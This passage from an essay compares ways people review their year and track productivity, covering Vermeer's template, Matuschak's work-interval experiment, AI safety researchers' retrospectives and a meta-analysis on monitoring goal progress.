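METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this by giving everyone the same task, speeding up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The script's speed can also be measured without relying on anyone's impression. One person can't copy this design, because a second attempt at the same task benefits from the first.

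Knowing about such mistakes may help a little. In the survey, METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff had heard about the earlier trial and lowered their estimates, though they may also have overcorrected, or may do different work.

### Using a verdict without knowing the cause

Krakovna's reports of what failed are more trustworthy than her reports of what helped. She can tell that she ignored the reading blocks because she didn't read, but to tell whether the library helped, she has to guess how the same afternoon would have gone at her desk. Regression to the mean can also make a habit look helpful. If she tends to try things when she is doing badly, most of them should seem to work at first because she would probably have improved anyway, so one that repeatedly didn't is probably not worth another try in the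 same form.

The more time or inconvenience a habit involves, the more evidence it needs that it helps. A deliberately rough draft takes no extra time and an aversion list takes a few minutes, so Krakovna loses very little if she is wrong about their effects. A habit that takes several hours a week, or makes her hard for colleagues to reach, calls for something closer to the 16-week test.

The reasons she gives are useful even where the verdict is doubtful, because she can check them separately. She says closing email and chat failed partly because she needed information from them. She could test this by collecting everything she needs before she next closes them. If she still reopens them, missing information was not the main reason.

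## How other people review their year, and whether reviewing helps

Krakovna's reviews are fairly light compared with some others, such as the much longer process in *8,760 Hours* (Vermeer, 2016). *New Year Review Resources* calls Vermeer's process the classic template but describes Krakovna's version as more approachable.

Vermeer spends at least a few days on a review at the end of each year. Vermeer first describes the present state of twelve areas of life, including money, health, work, relationships, character and adventure, and likes to rate them from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good) and ask Hamming questions about each area and about life as a whole. This step alone can take several hours. Vermeer then describes an ideal future and draws three to five goals for the coming year from the gaps between the two descriptions.

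Vermeer's twelve areas make it harder to overlook something that isn't causing trouble yet, while Krakovna's worksheet is quicker because it goes straight to problems. But Vermeer's rule of writing any judgments on a separate sheet during the first step might suit her. The rule is meant to keep the description neutral, and someone prone to the judgment loop could easily read a low rating as a personal failure.

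Vermeer gives the results of four past goals. Two succeeded (backpacking abroad and paying off all debts) and one succeeded partly (writing 100,000 words, but with fewer blog posts than planned). Vermeer dropped the fourth, a hard climbing route, halfway through the year after losing interest in that kind of climbing. Vermeer also likes to choose a theme for the year, such as "independence", but in the first few years the themes had no effect on what happened.

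One person who tried a simplified version with a friend wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it took about two full days. The writer had doubted it would be worth the time but ended up recommending it to almost everyone. The two friends called each other every few hours during the review, shared their goals at the end, and talked regularly over the following year. The writer considers this one of the most valuable parts, so it's hard to tell how much the template contributed.

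### Shorter intervals and more numbers

In *Eight years of tracking my life statistics*, a scientist describes spending three to five minutes most mornings filling in a spreadsheet. Doing this every day would take 18 to 30 hours a year, more than the two-day review. The spreadsheet covers sleep, exercise, hours worked and stress on a scale of 1 to 10, among other things. A year into a research job, when nothing seemed to be working, the recorded hours showed that the scientist had at least been trying, and the stress ratings showed that earlier peaks had always passed. But the main benefit was that the small pleasure of recording a good day made the scientist want another one.

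Tara MacAulay, by contrast, tracks her mood and productivity for only a few days at a time because she can't stick to it for longer. During those days she records both about ten times a day. In *New Year Review Resources*, a coach describes an "efficiency audit" partly based on this. Clients spend about a week looking for wasteful ways of doing frequent tasks, then stop so that improving their process doesn't take up all their time.

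Lydia Nottingham, a student who also does AI safety research, makes resolutions roughly every two weeks. Her review from the end of 2025 covers research, studies, housing, food and friends. She gives up on two research projects, notices that she loses a day or two to each event she hosts, and decides to replace a reading group she organises with reading and posting on her own. Someone who reviews only once a year might have forgotten those lost days by December. But two weeks is far too short to show that a feeling like Krakovna's overwhelm keeps coming back with new triggers.

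| Person | How often | Scope | Use of numbers | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna | Yearly and quarterly | Problems, habits and approaches | Very little | Selected findings and two diagrams |
| Vermeer | Yearly, over at least a few days | Twelve areas of life | Ratings from 1 to 7 | The method and some past goals |
| MacAulay | Three or four days, once or twice a year | Sleep, caffeine, mood, productivity | Heavy | A short description |
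| Nottingham | Every two weeks | Research, studies and daily life | Little | Long written reviews |
| *Eight years of tracking my life statistics* | Most days, for a few minutes | Sleep, exercise, work, stress and more | Heavy | Charts of some measures |

### What other safety researchers changed

Researchers who review their work in public often write more about whether they chose the right problem than about their habits. In 2022, Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, published *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, which opens with six mistakes he made. One was staying with comfortable problems because it felt good to prove new theorems. In 2019, a colleague suggested that he put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. He told himself it made more sense to read more papers first, which he now calls a rationalization. He thinks he should have stopped working on impact measures much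 earlier. Krakovna has also stopped working on them.

Turner also used to worry about leaving himself open to criticism and deferred too much to high-status people. As an example of how he changed, he describes a new theory of alignment that his colleague Quintin Pope brought to him. Turner thought it had about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution, so he decided to draw attention to it quickly, although he would probably end up looking a little silly. His earlier deference may have been partly reasonable, since a new student who is confused by a paper has often misunderstood it. He had noticed four of the six mistakes only that spring, so he had little time to find out whether the changes would last.

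Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning a possible future AI that learns the way the brain does, reviewed 2025 in *My AGI safety research 2025 review 26 plans*. A year earlier, he had planned to move from neuroscience to the alignment problem itself, and he did. He found the new work much harder and less immediately satisfying, but he thinks it matters more. To keep his spirits up, he maintained a list of things he hadn't known in 2024. Such a list is useful for research with few visible results, although he decides himself what counts as knowing something.

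Byrnes's routines barely changed. He started using "self-dialogues" to think things through when stuck, and showed nearly all his finished drafts to language models, whose advice was usually bad but occasionally useful. His plan for 2026 is the same as for 2025.

A good decision can still turn out badly. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a researcher recalls getting little done in a training programme, partly because they worked on their weak mathematics instead of using their engineering skills. They then moved into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. That didn't go very well either, but they still endorse how they made the choice, given what they knew at the time.

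### Tools for the hardest research

In *Cultivating depth and stillness in research*, Matuschak (2022) objects to standard productivity advice. Task managers and calendars were essential in his earlier jobs, but now they help only with the least important parts of his work. As an independent design researcher, he mostly needs to keep his attention on a confusing problem when there is no obvious next step. He tends to flinch from the problem and turn to something he can finish, such as a prototype, background reading or administration. A task manager can make this worse by supplying a list of things to finish.

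A formula that Vermeer takes from Piers Steel's book on procrastination helps explain the difficulty:

Motivation = (expectancy × value) / (impulsiveness × delay)

Expectancy is how likely success seems, and delay is how long the reward takes to arrive. Halving expectancy or doubling delay halves motivation. Hard research has low expectancy and long delay. The formula is only a rough guide because its terms have no natural units, but blocking out time on a calendar doesn't change any of the four.

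The objection fits Krakovna's experience with calendar blocks, which she often ignored, and her tendency to choose logistical tasks over open-ended ones. It applies less to the methods that worked for her, such as working on paper. Matuschak does something similar after a bad stretch, when he goes to a different room with only a notebook. He also says traditional advice helps enormously when he just needs to get things done, and Krakovna has plenty of that kind of work too.

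He keeps a journal and reviews it weekly, monthly, quarterly and annually, though he thinks the exact format matters little. He also runs more careful experiments than most people who distrust productivity tools. For 40 days, he randomly chose each morning whether to work in intervals of 25, 35, 45 or 55 minutes, with five-minute breaks. He did almost an hour more of actual work on days with the two longest intervals. That is about what one would expect from the length of his breaks, which he had found actually took up 28% of his time on the 25-minute schedule, or nearly ten minutes each. With 55-minute intervals, breaks of that length would take up 15%, saving about 50 minutes over a six-and-a-half-hour morning.

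Shallow focus was about twice as common with the longest intervals as with the shortest, but the difference appeared only later in the day. He therefore switched to long intervals early in the morning and short ones towards the end. He tested each interval for ten days, so the difference between times of day could partly be luck. He reports adding about 45 minutes of work to his mornings since the change.

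A long review can also become a way to avoid research. Reviewing twelve areas of life is absorbing, has a clear end and feels responsible, so it is tempting when a research problem has no clear next step.

### Evidence on monitoring progress

*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence on whether reviewing helps. It combined 138 studies with nearly 20,000 participants. Each study randomly assigned some people to a programme that encouraged them to monitor their progress towards a goal. On average, these people did better than the comparison group by 0.40 standard deviations. If results follow a normal distribution, the average person in the monitoring group did better than about 66% of the comparison group.

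The true effect may be smaller, because small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. A statistical correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.19, which would put the average participant ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. Harkin and colleagues think this overcorrects, because the studies varied so much. The estimate from studies with at least 35 people per group was 0.33.

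What people monitored made a large difference, as these effect sizes show:

| | Effect on behaviour | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring behaviour, such as snacking | 0.79 | 0.14 (could be zero) |
| Monitoring outcomes, such as weight | 0.17 (could be zero) | 0.62 |

By analogy, logging hours of focused work should increase the hours logged, but it may do little for the research. Monitoring the research directly would be better, but there is nothing to measure every week.

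Effects were larger when people kept written records (0.43, against 0.29 without them) and when they told someone about their progress. The effect was 0.19 when people kept their progress private, 0.47 when they reported it and 0.55 when they monitored it in public. These comparisons are between different studies, though, and a programme in which people report their progress may also be better in other ways.

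This evidence may not apply to a yearly review, because only one of the 138 studies was about something other than health, and most monitoring was far more frequent, such as daily step counts or regular weighing. If a habit lapses at a random time, the next check is on average half an interval away, which is three or four days with weekly checks, about six weeks with quarterly reviews and six months with a yearly one. Krakovna's quarterly reviews and meetings with her accountability partner are therefore closer to what the studies tested than her yearly worksheet is.

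The goals in these studies were also mostly settled in advance. Someone with high blood pressure rarely needs to ask whether to lower it, whereas Turner and Byrnes mainly needed to decide what to work on. Adding a prompt to review the goals didn't significantly increase the effect of monitoring, but participants probably had little reason to change them.

*Design Recommendations for Self-Monitoring in the Workplace* (Meyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2017) covers work closer to research. For three weeks, 43 software developers at one large company used a program that recorded their computer use, asked them roughly once an hour how productive they felt, and showed them daily and weekly summaries. In the final survey, 81.5% said the program had made them more aware of their work and productivity. One developer had always believed mornings were the productive time but found that afternoons were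 just as good.

Only 40.7% said they had tried to change any habits as a result. Some others didn't know what to change, and several wanted more specific suggestions. The study had no control group and didn't test whether anyone got more done. The volunteers were also probably keener on self-tracking than most people. Still, the gap between noticing and acting matches Krakovna's experience with drawing and poetry.

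### Publishing a review

vgel, in *2022 a mitigated success*, gives public accountability as one reason for posting a yearly review. Publishing can also bring corrections. Byrnes invites readers to argue that he should spend his time differently. He credits a coworker with catching a critical mistake in a draft research post, which led him to rethink and rewrite it completely.

Judging by the figures from Harkin and colleagues, most of the benefit of accountability seems to come from telling anyone at all. Moving from private monitoring to reporting added 0.28, and moving on to public monitoring added only another 0.08. "Public" meant something like weighing oneself in a weight-loss class, where other people are likely to notice if someone stops coming. Few blog readers will check in December whether the author kept a promise from January. An accountability partner can check, and can hear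 things the author would never post.

Writers leave things out of public reviews for different reasons. In *2024 Year in Review*, Yan (2024) says some newer goals feel too personal to share for now. The scientist in *Eight years of tracking my life statistics* keeps some measures private out of worry that writing about them publicly would kill their motivation, not out of embarrassment. Another risk is that someone who fears criticism, as Turner does, will find it easier to admit mistakes they have already fixed. Turner had already fixed most of the mistakes in his own list.

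Clear answers three questions each year in *Annual Reviews*: what went well, what didn't go so well, and what he is working toward. Asking about failures makes them harder to skip, though he still chooses which ones to mention.

Published reviews are also a selected sample. Suppose 100 people review their year, the review has no effect, and half of them have a good year anyway. If 60% of those with a good year publish their review but only 20% of the others do, readers will see 30 good years and 10 bad ones. Recommendations of review templates are selected too, because people who abandon a template after an hour seldom write about it. Similarly, an account of eight years of tracking can come only from someone who kept it up that long.

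Rosenstock (2023), by contrast, publicly committed to a regular review practice in a December 2021 post, but when he reread the post a year later, he had never started. He then attended a friend's online review workshop and decided to try again.
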